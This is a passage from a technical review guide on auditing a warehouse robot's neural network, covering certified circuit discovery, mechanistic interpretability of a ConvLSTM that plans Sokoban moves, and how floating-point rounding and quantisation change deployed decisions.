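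The guarantee for these experiments covers one changed image in a set of 50, with 99.9% confidence. With 1,000 images per class, Anani and colleagues could delete 99% of the images in each run and extend the guarantee to 59 changes while keeping the circuits accurate. The extra computing time is modest because the software can reuse each image's scores.

The theorem states that a certified channel remains certified after the permitted changes, but the proof supports a slightly weaker guarantee, that the majority vote stays the same. A channel whose vote fell from 95% to 55% would keep its majority but miss the 95% threshold for certification, so a second reviewer who had changed one photograph could obtain a smaller certified circuit.

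On ordinary photographs, the certified circuits identified the right class 95% of the time, compared with 83% for uncertified circuits and 78% for the full network. On a set of unusually difficult photographs, the certified circuits scored 94%, the uncertified circuits 60% and the full network 7%. But each circuit was tested only on images of its own class, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would have scored 100% on crocodiles. Also, a circuit that classifies 94% of the difficult photographs correctly does not faithfully describe what the network does with them, since the network classifies only 7% correctly.

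A safety reviewer may be most interested in the channels on which the method made no decision. For digital watches, the certified circuit kept channels that responded to watch faces, while many of the undecided ones responded to hands and wrists. Anani and colleagues regard this as the removal of spurious cues, but the cues remain in the network. If the robot had learned to recognise people partly by the pallet trucks they pull, a certified circuit could omit the pallet-truck channel and make the robot look safer than it is.

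The guarantee does not cover changing an image's pixels, using a different search method, or replacing most of the original photographs with ones from a new warehouse. Other researchers have used formal verification to certify that a fixed circuit stays faithful under small changes to its input, but Anani and colleagues note that this work is limited to small networks and datasets, including one of traffic signs. They also warn that people could mistake a certified circuit for a complete explanation of the network.

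## Reading a network that plays Sokoban from pixels to moves

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) combine the methods of the last three sections to trace the computation of a ConvLSTM that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, from input pixels to the choice of a move. They believe nobody has described a network of this complexity in more detail, although they call their account partial. Their study is probably the closest worked example for someone reviewing a robot that uses a ConvLSTM.

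### The game and the network

In Sokoban, an agent moves around a grid and pushes boxes onto targets. It cannot pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one push can make the level unsolvable. The training levels are 10×10 squares, with walls around the edge, four boxes and four targets. The input image has one pixel per square, and the pixel's colour shows what is there: green for the agent, brown for a box, red for a target and black for a wall.

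*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced this type of network and argued that it learns to plan. Nothing in the design stores a plan or a model of the game's rules, so any planning has to come from training.

An encoder processes the image with two convolutional layers that use 4×4 kernels and no activation function. Its output $e$ goes to three ConvLSTM layers with 32 channels each, for a total of 96 hidden channels. Before every move, the network runs the three layers in sequence three times, and the third layer's result feeds back into the first. Each run through the three layers is called a tick. A final block of ordinary layers then turns the third layer's maps into a move. The network has 1.29 million weights, about 0.8 million of them in the final block. After two billion training steps, it solved 99.3% of ordinary levels, 76.6% of medium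 ones and 42.8% of hard ones.

For each gate $g$ of layer $d$ at tick $n$, the layer first computes a sum of convolutions:

$$a_g=W_{ge}*e+W_{g1}*h_{d-1}^{\,n}+W_{g2}*h_d^{\,n-1}+b_g$$

The terms come from the image, from the layer below and from the layer's own previous hidden state, followed by a constant. (For the first layer, the third layer's result from the previous tick takes the place of the layer below.) Then

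$$i=\tanh(a_i),\quad j=\sigma(a_j),\quad f=\sigma(a_f),\quad o=\tanh(a_o)$$

$$c_d^{\,n}=f\odot c_d^{\,n-1}+i\odot j,\qquad h_d^{\,n}=o\odot\tanh\big(c_d^{\,n}\big)$$

Unlike in the first section, $i$ here is the new candidate and $j$ is the gate that admits it. The output gate is unusual because it uses tanh, so its value can be negative and reverse the sign of what passes through.

This network hardly uses $c$ as long-term memory, although that is its intended role in an LSTM. Replacing the old $c$ with its average at the start of every move lowered the solve rate by about 21%, and doing the same to the forget gate lowered it by less than 3%. When the team replaced $h$ or any of the other three gates in this way, the network solved no levels. Most of the memory therefore passes from one move to the next through $h$ and the kernels that read it, so the team concentrated on those.

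### Merging the first kernels into one

The encoder's own channels mean little to a person. But no non-linear step separates the encoder from the sum inside each gate, so the three convolutions between the image and that sum can become one. In one dimension, suppose that a layer computes $y_n=x_n+2x_{n+1}$ and the next computes $z_n=y_n-y_{n+1}$. Substituting the first into the second gives

$$z_n=x_n+x_{n+1}-2x_{n+2}$$

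Two kernels of width 2 have become one of width 3. In the same way, kernels of width 4, 4 and 3 merge into one of width 4 + 4 − 1 + 3 − 1 = 9. For the output gate, with $W_1$ and $W_2$ as the encoder's kernels, the merged kernel $A$ satisfies

$$W_{oe}*\big(W_2*(W_1*x+b_1)+b_2\big)=A*x+b$$

Taufeeque and colleagues note that the merge is exact except for edge effects, but on a 10×10 board these can reach most squares. Each layer pads its input with zeros, whereas the merged kernel treats the intermediate maps as if they continued past the border. The second and third kernels together span six squares, and a window of six fits into a row of ten in only five positions, so the merge is guaranteed to be exact on only 25 of the 100 squares. It may be a good approximation on the rest, but a reviewer who uses the merged kernel should compare its output with the original layers' output near the borders.

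The merged kernels are easy to read because each colour stands for one kind of object. In the first ConvLSTM layer, the kernels for channels that deal with moving a box right mostly add activation to squares right of a box or the agent, and to squares left of a target. These activations are the first pieces of a path, one starting at the box and the other ending at the target.

### Reading the plan from single channels

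The team inspected all 96 channels by hand and sorted them by what a strong activation marks.

| Group | Channels | What a strong activation marks |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | A square from which a box will move in the channel's direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | A square from which the agent will move in the channel's direction |
| Combined path | 29 | Future moves in two or more directions |
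| Next action, local | 4 | The agent's next move, at the agent's square |
| Next action, pooled | 4 | The agent's next move, across the whole board |
| Entity | 8 | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent |
| No label | 21 | Nothing that the team could identify |

The first three groups are the 59 path channels, whose maps together form the plan. For example, if a box has to go down twice and then right twice, the box-down channels are active on the first two squares of its route and the box-right channels on the next two.

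Many of the raw maps are shifted by a square or two relative to the board, so someone who laid one directly over the board would often read the plan off the wrong squares. The team corrected the shifts by trying every offset of up to two squares and keeping the one that best fitted the board and the later moves. Some maps also mark a future move with a strongly negative value.

Each direction has several channels, partly because two boxes may cross the same square at different times. Short-term channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and long-term channels cover moves 10 to 50. For example, one box may be due to cross a square to the right before another crosses it downwards. The long-term down channel stores the second move early on, while the short-term right channel keeps the $j$ gate of the short-term down channel shut by sending it a negative signal. Once the first box has crossed,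 the signal stops, the gate opens, and the second move passes into the short-term down channel.

### Following one box to its target

One level the team built has a target below and to the right of a box. The box can reach it by two equally good routes, down and then right or right and then down. The merged kernels activate the first squares of both routes within the first move.

Other kernels, which connect the path channels to one another, then lengthen these pieces. Taufeeque and colleagues call them plan extension kernels. In idealised form, the two for a box-right channel are

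$$K_{\text{forward}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\1&0&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad K_{\text{backward}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&1\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

With the forward kernel, each square takes its new value from the square on its left, so an active path grows to the right, away from the box. The backward kernel makes a path grow to the left from the target. A push to the right moves a box one square to the right, so these kernels encode one of the game's rules. Other kernels pass activation between the channels for different directions, which lets a path turn a corner. Their weights are smaller, so a path generally continues straight until something blocks it.

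On their own, the extension kernels would continue a path past the target or into a wall. Negative signals from the encoder and from the channels that mark targets cancel the activation there, so the path stops.

Both routes are now complete or nearly so, and the box's square has strong activations for both "down" and "right". The short-term channels for different directions suppress one another at the same square, and each reinforces itself. A toy version of this, with $u$ for down and $r$ for right, is

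$$u'=2u-r,\qquad r'=2r-u$$

where the layer limits both values to between 0 and 1. If $u$ starts at 0.55 and $r$ at 0.50, the next values are 0.60 and 0.45, then 0.75 and 0.30, then 1 and 0. A tiny lead has become a decision. In the real network, "down" reinforces itself slightly more than "right" does, which settles the tie in its favour. When the team set the kernels between the two directions to zero, both routes stayed active.

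The network then converts the box's path into a move. The agent must stand above a box to push it down, so kernels copy the box-down path into an agent-down channel, one square higher. The agent channels also extend a path from the agent to the box. Four more channels pick out the move at the agent's current square. Pooling spreads that move across the whole board in another four channels, which feed into the final block. After the move, the image shows the agent and perhaps a box in new positions, and the merged kernels cancel the completed part of the agent's path.

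### Backing out of a dead end

A path that grows by simple rules will sometimes go the wrong way. The team traced one such error on a 20×20 level. The path growing back from the target reached a junction and continued straight, because the straight kernels are stronger. It turned at one wall and then ran into another, where the output gate produced a strongly negative value.

The extension kernels copy negative values just as they copy positive ones. The backward kernel had built the path away from the target, and the forward kernel now carried the negative value back along that path towards the junction. The wrong branch faded, and the other branch grew in its place and met the path coming from the box.

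To test the explanation, the team forced the values on the wall squares to be positive. The wrong branch survived, and the resulting plan ran through a wall. They then made the same change in cases, drawn from 512 levels, where a path had lost more than half of its activation in one step next to a negative square. This prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels but only 48.9% for short-term ones. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that short-term channels also use negative values to choose between rival directions, and the test did not filter out those cases. That explanation is reasonable, but without a filtered test, the account of backtracking is much better supported for the long-term channels.

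### Why the agent sometimes walks in circles

Each convolution extends a path by one square, so a long plan takes several ticks to form. Several layers have channels for the same direction, which speeds this up. On the 20×20 level, the paths grew by seven to ten squares in the first four moves. Even so, the agent often has to move before the plan is finished.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, had already used probes to measure how much this hurts performance in the same network. When they showed it the opening position for six extra steps before its first move, the share of medium levels it solved rose from 76.6% to 81.3%. About 6.9% of levels became solvable with the extra steps, and 2.2% became unsolvable. *Pacing Outside the Box* (2024), the plain-language account of that work, describes a level in which the agent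 blocks itself without the extra time but succeeds with it.

The trained network also gains computing time on its own. Near the start of a level, the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though training slightly penalizes every step. The 2024 team recorded 13,702 such cycles. At the start of a cycle, the plan that the probe extracted matched the later moves less well than at comparable moments elsewhere (an F1 score of 51%, against 68%), but it improved faster while the agent circled. Giving the network six extra steps to compute before its first move removed about three quarters of the early cycles. When the team retrained the network with a smaller penalty for standing still, the agent stood still instead of walking in many of the cycles.

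This is good evidence that most of the circling serves a purpose. A reviewer who saw a robot hesitate at the start of a task might reasonably record it as a fault, and an engineer might train it away. If the hesitation served a similar purpose, removing it would make the robot faster but its decisions worse.

### How strong the evidence is

The best test of where the network stores its plan is an ablation of memory alone. The team erased only a channel's previous value and let the network recompute the channel from a single observation, because setting the channel to zero would also have removed whatever it computes from the current image. Erasing the previous values of the 59 path channels cut the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels.

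Ablating more channels tends to do more damage whatever they contain, so the team also erased the memory of random sets of 37 path channels. That cut the solve rate by 41.3%, still about four times the 10.5% drop from erasing the 37 non-path channels. Reviewers who ablate a group of channels should include a control like this. But the 10.5% drop is not negligible, and the test does not separate the effect of the 21 unlabelled channels from that of the 16 other non-path channels.

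The team also changed the activations of path channels at 10,000 moments of play to make the agent do something different. This succeeded in 86.3% of cases for the box channels and 53.2% for the agent channels. The scoring is generous, since an attempt counts as a success if the agent takes any of the alternative moves. The team's reason is that some of those moves would ruin the level, and the network is hard to steer into those. The 2024 box probe scored 82.5% by this method, but 49.3% when averaged over all the alternatives. The figure for the box channels would presumably also fall if it were averaged this way.

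By the same measure, the box channels are hardly better than the box probe, since each result has an error margin of more than two points. The agent channels do much better than the agent probe, which scored 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that probes also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan, which helps predict moves but not change them.

They attribute the low score for agent channels to the many moments when the agent is pushing a box and the box channels determine the move. An independent result fits this explanation. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a separately trained network of the same design. They trained probes with only 160 parameters each to predict, from one square of the hidden state at a time, the directions in which the agent would step onto that square and push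 a box off it. They then added the vectors learned by the probes to the hidden state to steer the agent onto a longer route.

Steering the agent's path through the third layer worked 98.8% of the time in 200 levels where the agent had to walk to the boxes before pushing any. In 200 levels where the detour was for a box, steering worked 80.6% of the time. Random directions of similar size worked 27.8% of the time for the agent, though this rate varied widely between attempts, and 4.1% of the time for boxes, so the agent's route was evidently easy to disturb. The levels of each type are all variants of 25 handmade designs, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests.

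Bush and colleagues also watched the plans develop and concluded that the network searches forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, but they offered no mechanism. The extension kernels provide one, and because this evidence comes from a second network and a different method, it makes the overall picture considerably more credible.

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues reported, with low confidence, that the network does not compare several plans before choosing one, because their probes had found no sign of it. The later paper overturned this finding by reading single channels and kernels, which revealed rival routes active at the same time. When a method finds no sign of a behavior, the method may simply be unsuited to detecting it.

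Taufeeque and colleagues repeated part of the analysis on four more networks trained from different random seeds. An automatic procedure labelled channels that predicted a type of move very accurately. It found between 28 and 36 planning channels in each network, including short- and long-term ones, and the averaged extension kernels looked similar. Most of the networks also had the pattern of mutual suppression. On the original network, the procedure reached an F1 score of 73.7% for box and agent channels, so the counts are rough. The comparison covers only structure and doesn't include the ablations and interventions that support the account of the original network.

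Averaging also makes the kernels look cleaner than they are. The clean forward and backward patterns appear when the team averages many kernels. Many individual box-down kernels have the ideal pattern, but most do not. The team describes most of the exceptions as shifted copies or copies with an extra square or two. That may well be true, but averaging also hides small weights like those that remain unexplained in the curve detectors.

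### A failure and its repair

The network solves every zig-zag level up to 15×15 but fails on all those 16×16 or larger, however many extra steps it gets at the start. In these levels, the agent has to take boxes from the left side to targets on the right through a series of vertical lanes, which a person would find tedious but easy.

The final block accepts only 10×10 maps, so for these tests the team replaced it with a probe that chose the same move as the original 77.9% of the time on medium levels. The network that failed was therefore a modified version of the trained one. But the probe is unlikely to be the main cause of the failure, because it worked on every size up to 15×15.

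The path channels suggest a better explanation. On a large level, their activations fade as the path gets longer, and the plan stops after about 10 to 15 squares. Training used only 10×10 boards, so the kernels never had to carry a path much further. The fading is sensitive to kernel strength. In a simplified calculation where each extension multiplies the activation by 0.8, 3.5% is left after 15 squares. Making the kernels 1.2 times as strong would raise the factor to 0.96 and leave 54%.

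To make this repair, the team multiplied the kernels that update and maintain the hidden state by 1.2, with no further training. The altered network solved zig-zag levels up to 25×25. It also solved the 40×40 version of the level with the dead end, while the original network had failed on the 30×30 version. On larger levels, the activations faded as before.

A factor of 1.4 made the network brittle. On the 40×40 level with the dead end, the plan got stuck in a loop and the activations elsewhere became chaotic. In the simplified calculation, 1.4 raises the factor to 1.12, so activations grow instead of fading, and a wrong path might be too strong to remove. The paper's main text gives 1.4 as the factor that solved a 40×40 level, but the detailed account in its appendix gives 1.2.

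The team also tried strengthening only the kernels of the path channels, but this worked less well than strengthening all the kernels that maintain the hidden state. If the path channels alone extended plans, the narrower change should have been enough. Perhaps it upset the balance between the paths and the signals that stop them, or some of the unlabelled channels also help to extend the paths.

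The 2024 team found the failure by trying larger and larger levels, before anyone had identified the path channels, so the account explained the failure only afterwards. A repair based on the account then worked, which would have been less likely if the account were false. But the team tried several ways of scaling the weights and kept the best one, so for a safety reviewer the repair's success is weaker evidence than a prediction written down in advance.

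Researchers could have used the account to predict the failure. They could have measured how quickly activations fade along paths on 10×10 boards, estimated the distance at which they become too weak, and built levels with paths just shorter and just longer than that distance.

A better example of prediction concerns how the network chooses between routes. The extension kernels suggest that the route that connects first wins. Short routes usually connect first, so the network normally sends boxes by the shortest route, and an observer might conclude that it compares lengths. To separate the two explanations, the team wrote two unfinished paths into the hidden state, one 13 squares long and the other 7. With two squares missing from each, the longer path won. With three missing from the longer path and two from the shorter, the shorter path won. Watching the network play would probably not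 have suggested this test, though the test requires a hidden state that might never occur in normal use.

### What remains unexplained

The 21 unlabelled channels are more than a fifth of the total. The team describes them as not very useful, which is plausible because erasing the non-path channels' memory had only a small effect. But that effect is an average over many levels, so a channel that mattered on one level in a thousand would barely change it.

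Labelled and unlabelled channels are also not sharply distinct. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to reproduce each channel's activations from a weighted sum of 17 simple features, such as the positions of targets and the future moves of boxes. The correlation with the actual activations averaged 0.66 for box channels and 0.48 for combined path channels, compared with 0.40 for unlabelled channels. They regard these as lower bounds, since a weighted sum of these features cannot capture a plan that develops gradually or an alternative that the network later rejects. Still, a label such as "box right" leaves out much of what the channel does.

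Some behaviour is also still unexplained. The agent sometimes pushes one box partway, moves another, and returns to the first to save steps, but the account does not cover how or when it switches between boxes. Starting the agent one square away, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can change which plan it chooses for no apparent reason.

The 2024 paper describes a level of the normal training size in which the agent can push either of two boxes onto the same target. It pushes one box on, removes it, pushes the other on, and repeats this indefinitely. This may be related to the unexplained switching between boxes. The team considers such cases rare, but the network fails on 23.4% of medium levels and 57.2% of hard ones, and the account explains few of those failures individually.

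### Why a small grid world flatters the method

Sokoban suits this kind of analysis unusually well because a box is a single brown pixel in the input image, so most of the work described in the section on convolutional layers has no counterpart here. A person in a warehouse may cover thousands of pixels and look different in every frame. Recognising that person would take many layers with non-linear steps between them, and such layers cannot be merged into one kernel.

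The game's rules are local, so a 3×3 kernel can represent a move. The hidden state's maps match the board square by square, and many of the network's channels have one clear meaning. When the 2024 team trained sparse autoencoders on the hidden state, every interpretable feature they found was already available in a single channel, usually in a cleaner form. Reading channels one at a time would be much less reliable in a network where features share channels.

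The whole board is also always visible, so the network's memory, which holds plans, never has to preserve the position of something the image no longer shows. The robot's memory must do this when a worker passes behind a shelf. Labels are very easy to get, because a recording of the game shows exactly where each box went next. Replaying a warehouse shift thousands of times with one person moved a metre to the left is possible only in simulation.

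The Sokoban research grew out of an even simpler case. *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a note on the Alignment Forum, describes a recurrent convolutional network that solves mazes with only one route between any two points. Its author found the method clever but so narrow that the network was not very useful for studying more capable networks. Going from these mazes to Sokoban was a large step, and going from Sokoban to a robot's camera would be a larger one. Taufeeque and colleagues warn that other designs, or the same design on another game, may learn a quite different algorithm.

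## Finding numerical error in the deployed network

The warehouse robot's processor stores each number in a fixed number of bits and rounds after almost every operation. So far, we have ignored this rounding in describing the robot's vest channel and memory. The deployed network is the network as it runs on the robot's hardware and software, including the rounding. Its outputs can differ from those the same weights produce on the manufacturer's workstation. Most of these differences are far too small to affect a stop command, and the reviewer's task is to find the ones large enough to do so.

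### Why the order of addition matters

Most networks use floating-point numbers, which are a binary form of scientific notation. Single precision takes 32 bits and keeps 24 binary digits of each number, or about seven decimal digits. Double precision takes 64 bits and keeps 53 binary digits, or about sixteen decimal ones. Above $2^{24}$, which is 16,777,216, single precision can represent only every second whole number. This has an odd consequence:

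$$(2^{24}+1)-2^{24}=\begin{cases}0&\text{in single precision}\\1&\text{in double precision}\end{cases}$$

In single precision, the computer rounds $2^{24}+1$ to $2^{24}$, so $(2^{24}+1)-2^{24}$ gives 0. Calculating $(2^{24}-2^{24})+1$ instead gives 1 in both single and double precision. The order of a sum can therefore change its result, which never happens in exact arithmetic.

Each number a convolution outputs is a sum of many products. A 3×3 kernel that reads 64 channels adds 576 products per output, and different processors add them in different orders. One processor might keep four running totals and combine them at the end, while another keeps eight. Both methods are valid, but their results often differ in the last digit or two.

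Some software also replaces the multiplications themselves. Suppose that a kernel with weights $k_1,k_2,k_3$ slides along four inputs $x_1,\dots,x_4$. Calculating the two outputs directly takes six multiplications:

$$y_1=x_1k_1+x_2k_2+x_3k_3,\qquad y_2=x_2k_1+x_3k_2+x_4k_3$$

Winograd convolution needs only four, because it prepares the combinations of weights in advance:

$$m_1=(x_1-x_3)k_1,\quad m_2=(x_2+x_3)\tfrac{k_1+k_2+k_3}{2},\quad m_3=(x_3-x_2)\tfrac{k_1-k_2+k_3}{2},\quad m_4=(x_2-x_4)k_3$$

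$$y_1=m_1+m_2+m_3,\qquad y_2=m_2-m_3-m_4$$

The two methods agree in exact arithmetic, but rounding can make their results differ. Suppose the kernel is (1, 0, 0), which copies the leftmost input, and the computer keeps two significant digits. If the first three inputs are 0.12, 0 and 9, the direct method gives 0.12. In the Winograd method, $m_1$ is −8.88, which the computer rounds to −8.9, while $m_2$ and $m_3$ are both 4.5, so the total is 0.1. The input of 9 should have cancelled out, but it left a rounding error.

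Winograd convolution needs fewer multiplications per output when it computes larger blocks of output together. For a 3×3 kernel, the direct method needs nine multiplications per output, Winograd with 2×2 blocks needs four, and Winograd with 4×4 blocks needs 2.25. Barabasz, Anderson and colleagues (2018) proved in *Error Analysis and Improving the Accuracy of Winograd Convolution* that the worst-case error bound grows at least exponentially with block size. Typical errors are smaller than the worst case, but a reviewer should still find out which algorithm each layer of the robot's network uses.

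### How much the platform changes the output

In *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023) ran trained image classifiers on 75 hardware configurations. The same network, given the same input, produced up to 26 different sets of output scores.

Sixty-four of the configurations ran the network on an ordinary processor (CPU). Each gave the same result every time, but the results differed between configurations. The main cause was how many numbers a processor can handle in one instruction, which affects the order of addition. Using more cores reduced the disagreement. Nine types of processor produced five different outputs with two cores each, but only three with 16 or more, because each core then had too few numbers to fill its widest instructions.

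The graphics processors (GPUs) were less predictable. No two of them gave identical scores, and 39 of the 99 outputs tested on GPUs varied between runs on the same device. At start-up, the software times several convolution algorithms on random data and selects the fastest for each layer. It times each one only once, so a brief delay elsewhere in the computer can change which one it selects. In 33 runs on one GPU, Schlögl and colleagues recorded six different sequences of algorithms and four different outputs. A robot using this kind of software could produce slightly different scores after a restart. A setting that fixes the choice of algorithm makes a single GPU's scores more repeatable, but different GPUs support different algorithms and may still produce different scores.

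Numerical error can grow or shrink from one layer to the next. In an 18-layer classifier, activations already differed between platforms after the first convolution, and later convolutions usually increased the differences. But the ReLUs reduced them, and one convolution eliminated some of them. Two platforms with the same final scores may therefore have had different activations in intermediate layers, which matters to a reviewer who wants to intervene on one of those activations.

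These differences rarely changed the label of a natural image. Schlögl and colleagues show one image that two Intel processors labelled "shirt" with a confidence of 0.98742348 and an AMD processor labelled "shirt" with 0.98742346. On another image, which an earlier project had found by searching for such cases, the Intel processors gave "shirt" at 0.50000011 and the AMD processor gave "coat" at 0.49999996. The second image was almost exactly on the boundary between the two labels, so a tiny discrepancy was enough to change the result.

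An image whose pixels take only 256 levels of brightness, like those from a real camera, can still be so close to a tie that a network's label for it depends on the mathematical library used. *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends* (Möller, Pirch and colleagues, 2025) found such images by restricting its search to valid pixel values. These libraries do the matrix arithmetic for machine-learning software, and the specification they share does not fix the order of calculation. The paper compared six libraries on three image datasets, and some of its images received three different labels from one network. The search had full access to the network and the libraries, so it proves that such images exist but not that a robot is likely to encounter one.

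Platform differences can have larger effects in other kinds of model. *AlphaFold 3* predicts protein structures by generating several candidates and ranking them. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026) reports that switching between two accelerators changed the top candidate in 20.7% of predictions, even with the same random seed. Storing activations in single precision reduced this only to 20.0%. The two accelerators agreed once the software also multiplied single-precision numbers at the highest available precision, which was not the default. These results are weak evidence of how often an image classifier would change its answer, but they are a good reason to check the precision at which the robot's own hardware multiplies single-precision numbers.

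### What quantisation changes

Many small devices use quantisation to save memory and time, which introduces much larger errors. It replaces floating-point numbers with whole numbers, often in eight bits, which allow only 256 values. An activation $x$ becomes

$$q=\mathrm{round}(x/s)+z,\qquad \hat{x}=s\,(q-z)$$

where $s$ is the step size, $z$ is the whole number that represents zero, and $\hat{x}$ is the value that the network effectively uses. With $s=0.02$ and $z=0$, the whole numbers from 0 to 255 cover activations from 0 to 5.1. An activation of 1.234 becomes 62, which stands for 1.24. An activation of 7 is out of range, so it becomes 255, or 5.1. Within the range, rounding can shift a value by up to 0.01. For a number of about 1.2 in single precision, the limit is 0.00000006.

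The conversion software usually chooses the step size from the range of activations it records while running the network on a set of calibration images. If none of those images shows a high-visibility vest in direct sunlight, that range may be too narrow for the activations such a vest produces. The calibration images therefore belong in the review, along with the training and test images.

*One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (Rane, 2026) measured how many decisions change when common tools convert a network for use on a device. The study covered four image classifiers and one text classifier, with 7,854 images and 1,938 sentences. None of the 34 strict single-precision conversions changed any decisions. This fits the earlier finding that platforms can produce different numerical outputs but the same labels. However, one tool's default "single-precision" build changed up to nine decisions per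 image classifier because it allowed less precise multiplication.

Eight-bit conversion reduced the accuracy of two compact image networks by between 2.6 and 84 percentage points, which any accuracy test would detect. Four conversions of the other two image networks kept accuracy within one point of the original but changed between 2.42% and 4.07% of decisions. The conversion with the most changes corrected 102 of the original network's errors and introduced 114 new ones, so its accuracy fell by only 0.15 points. About a hundred more images changed from one wrong label to another. A manufacturer who reports only that accuracy is "unchanged after quantisation" has therefore not shown that the network still makes the same decisions.

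Most of the affected images were ones to which the original network had given two classes nearly equal top probabilities. In a typical case, it gave "golden retriever" a probability of 0.14 and "cocker spaniel" 0.12, and the converted network reversed the order. The margin is the difference between the two highest probabilities. In one converted network, 84% of the changed decisions were among the tenth of images with the smallest margins. This pattern was weaker in the two networks whose accuracy quantisation had ruined, where many confident decisions changed too. A reviewer should therefore check accuracy first, and look at margins only if the conversion has preserved it.

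Rane also tried to find out which parts of the networks caused the changes. Rane restored one type of operation at a time to floating point, such as every convolution or every addition, and counted how many changed decisions returned to the original. Restoring every quantised operation repaired at least 95.7% of them, but restoring a single type repaired at most 61%, which was for the additions in ResNet-50 that merge two routes through the network. Just choosing different calibration images repaired 41% of the same changes, so less than 61% can be attributed to the additions. Restoring one type of operation also created some new errors. This exploratory test narrowed down the causes by type of operation, not by individual layer, and in one network the changes seemed to be spread throughout.

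Checking low-margin images worked better and took little compute. Before any conversion, the study picked the 200 training images with the smallest margins in the original network. Every image-network conversion that changed at least 0.5% of decisions on the full evaluation set also changed at least one decision among these 200. The exact conversions changed none of them. Random sets of 200 images caught 95% of the conversions that met the 0.5% threshold, so the advantage in detection is modest. But one conversion changed 51 of the low-margin decisions and only 10 of the random ones, which gives a reviewer many more examples to study. For the robot, the equivalent set would contain half-hidden people, vests in poor light, and other scenes where the stop command scores just above or below the best alternative.

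### Estimating the chance of a changed decision

A simple model relates the margin to the chance that quantisation changes a decision. Let $m$ be the original margin, and suppose that quantisation adds a random error to it with an average of zero and a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The decision changes if the error is large enough to reverse the sign of the margin. If the errors follow a normal distribution and do not depend on the margin,

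$$P(\text{flip})=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{|m|}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(a)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $a$. To estimate $\sigma$, the reviewer runs both versions on the same set of inputs and takes the standard deviation of the differences between their margins.

Suppose the robot scores "stop" at 2.3 and "drive on" at 2.1, a margin of 0.2, and $\sigma$ is 0.1. The probability that numerical error changes the command is $\Phi(-2)$, or about 2.3%. With a margin of 0.05 it rises to 31%. These percentages refer to many different images with similar margins, because a repeatable network gives the same command every time for the same image. Consecutive video frames are too alike to count as independent images, and a wrong decision on one frame may persist over many.

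In *The Vulnerability Window*, Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) tested this formula on reward models, which score the answers of language models, but not on image networks. For models that output a single score, the formula predicted too many changes in all 30 combinations of model and quantisation method, typically by 20–45%. Overpredicting is fairly safe, but for models that judge two answers by generating a verdict, the formula sometimes predicted too few changes. In the worst case, it predicted that 23.6% of decisions would change, and 37.6% did.

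The formula is least reliable for wide margins. At a margin of 0.5 in the robot example, it gives a probability of about 3 in 10 million, but the generative judges changed decisions at three to five standard deviations far more often than expected under a normal distribution. Ranking inputs by margin was still useful, but the formula did not improve the ranking. Directly measuring the share of changed decisions predicted the overall rate better than the formula did when the test data resembled the data used for the estimate. A reviewer could use the formula for a first estimate and then count the changed decisions on images from the warehouse.

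### Rounding errors in a recurrent layer

A recurrent layer feeds its own rounding errors back into the next time step. If each step multiplies an existing error by $a$ and adds a new error $\delta$, then

$$e(t+1)=a\,e(t)+\delta$$

Near a fixed point, each step multiplies the error in one direction of the hidden state by that direction's eigenvalue, $a$. If $a=1.1$, an initial error of $10^{-7}$, roughly the rounding error of a single-precision number near 1, passes 0.01 after about 121 steps even with no new errors, because $1.1^{121}$ is slightly more than 100,000. At five steps per second, this takes about 24 seconds. If $a=0.9$ and every step adds a new error of $10^{-7}$, the total levels off near $10^{-7}/(1-0.9)$, or $10^{-6}$, however long the robot runs.

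In the case in between, $a=1$ and the memory neither grows nor fades. An eight-hour shift at five steps per second has 144,000 steps. If each step adds an error of $10^{-7}$ in the same direction, the total reaches 0.014, but if the directions are random, it is typically around 0.00004. This difference is a good reason to test the rounding for consistent bias as well as size.

In a real recurrent layer, the factor changes as the hidden state moves, and functions such as tanh limit how far an error can grow. In the one-unit memory described earlier, $h(t+1)=\tanh(2h(t))$, errors shrink near the two stable states but double at every step near the boundary at zero. If one computer starts at $10^{-7}$ and another at $-10^{-7}$, their hidden states are near 0.1 and −0.1 after 20 steps, and 0.94 and −0.94 after 25, so they have stored opposite choices. An error that would vanish near a stable state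 can therefore change the stored choice if it occurs while the hidden state is near zero.

Video compression offers practical evidence that small differences build up in recurrent networks. *MLVC* (Pärnamaa, Lumiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurrent convolutional network developed at Microsoft. The sender and receiver each keep a hidden state, and the two states must stay nearly identical for the picture to be reconstructed correctly. When the devices contain different chips, small differences in each frame compound and can grow without limit unless corrected. The design therefore resynchronises both sides periodically.

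Activation functions caused much of the trouble. Many chips approximate curved functions, and manufacturers do not all use the same approximation. When the team used a curved function and ran the sender and receiver on different chips, the network needed 102% more data than a standard hardware encoder for the same picture quality. Replacing the curved function with a ReLU variant reduced the excess to 7%. The gates of an LSTM or ConvLSTM normally use curved functions (tanh and the sigmoid), so a reviewer should compare these functions' outputs on the robot's chip with exact values.

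The robot doesn't need to stay synchronised with a second network, but a reviewer testing a copy on a workstation needs that copy to match the robot's. After an hour of driving, accumulated numerical error may mean that a fixed point or memory test from the workstation no longer describes the robot's hidden state. Resetting the hidden state would clear the error but also erase any memory of a person behind a shelf. If engineers add a reset, it should happen where that memory isn't needed, such as at a charging station with the wheels locked.

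### Locating the error

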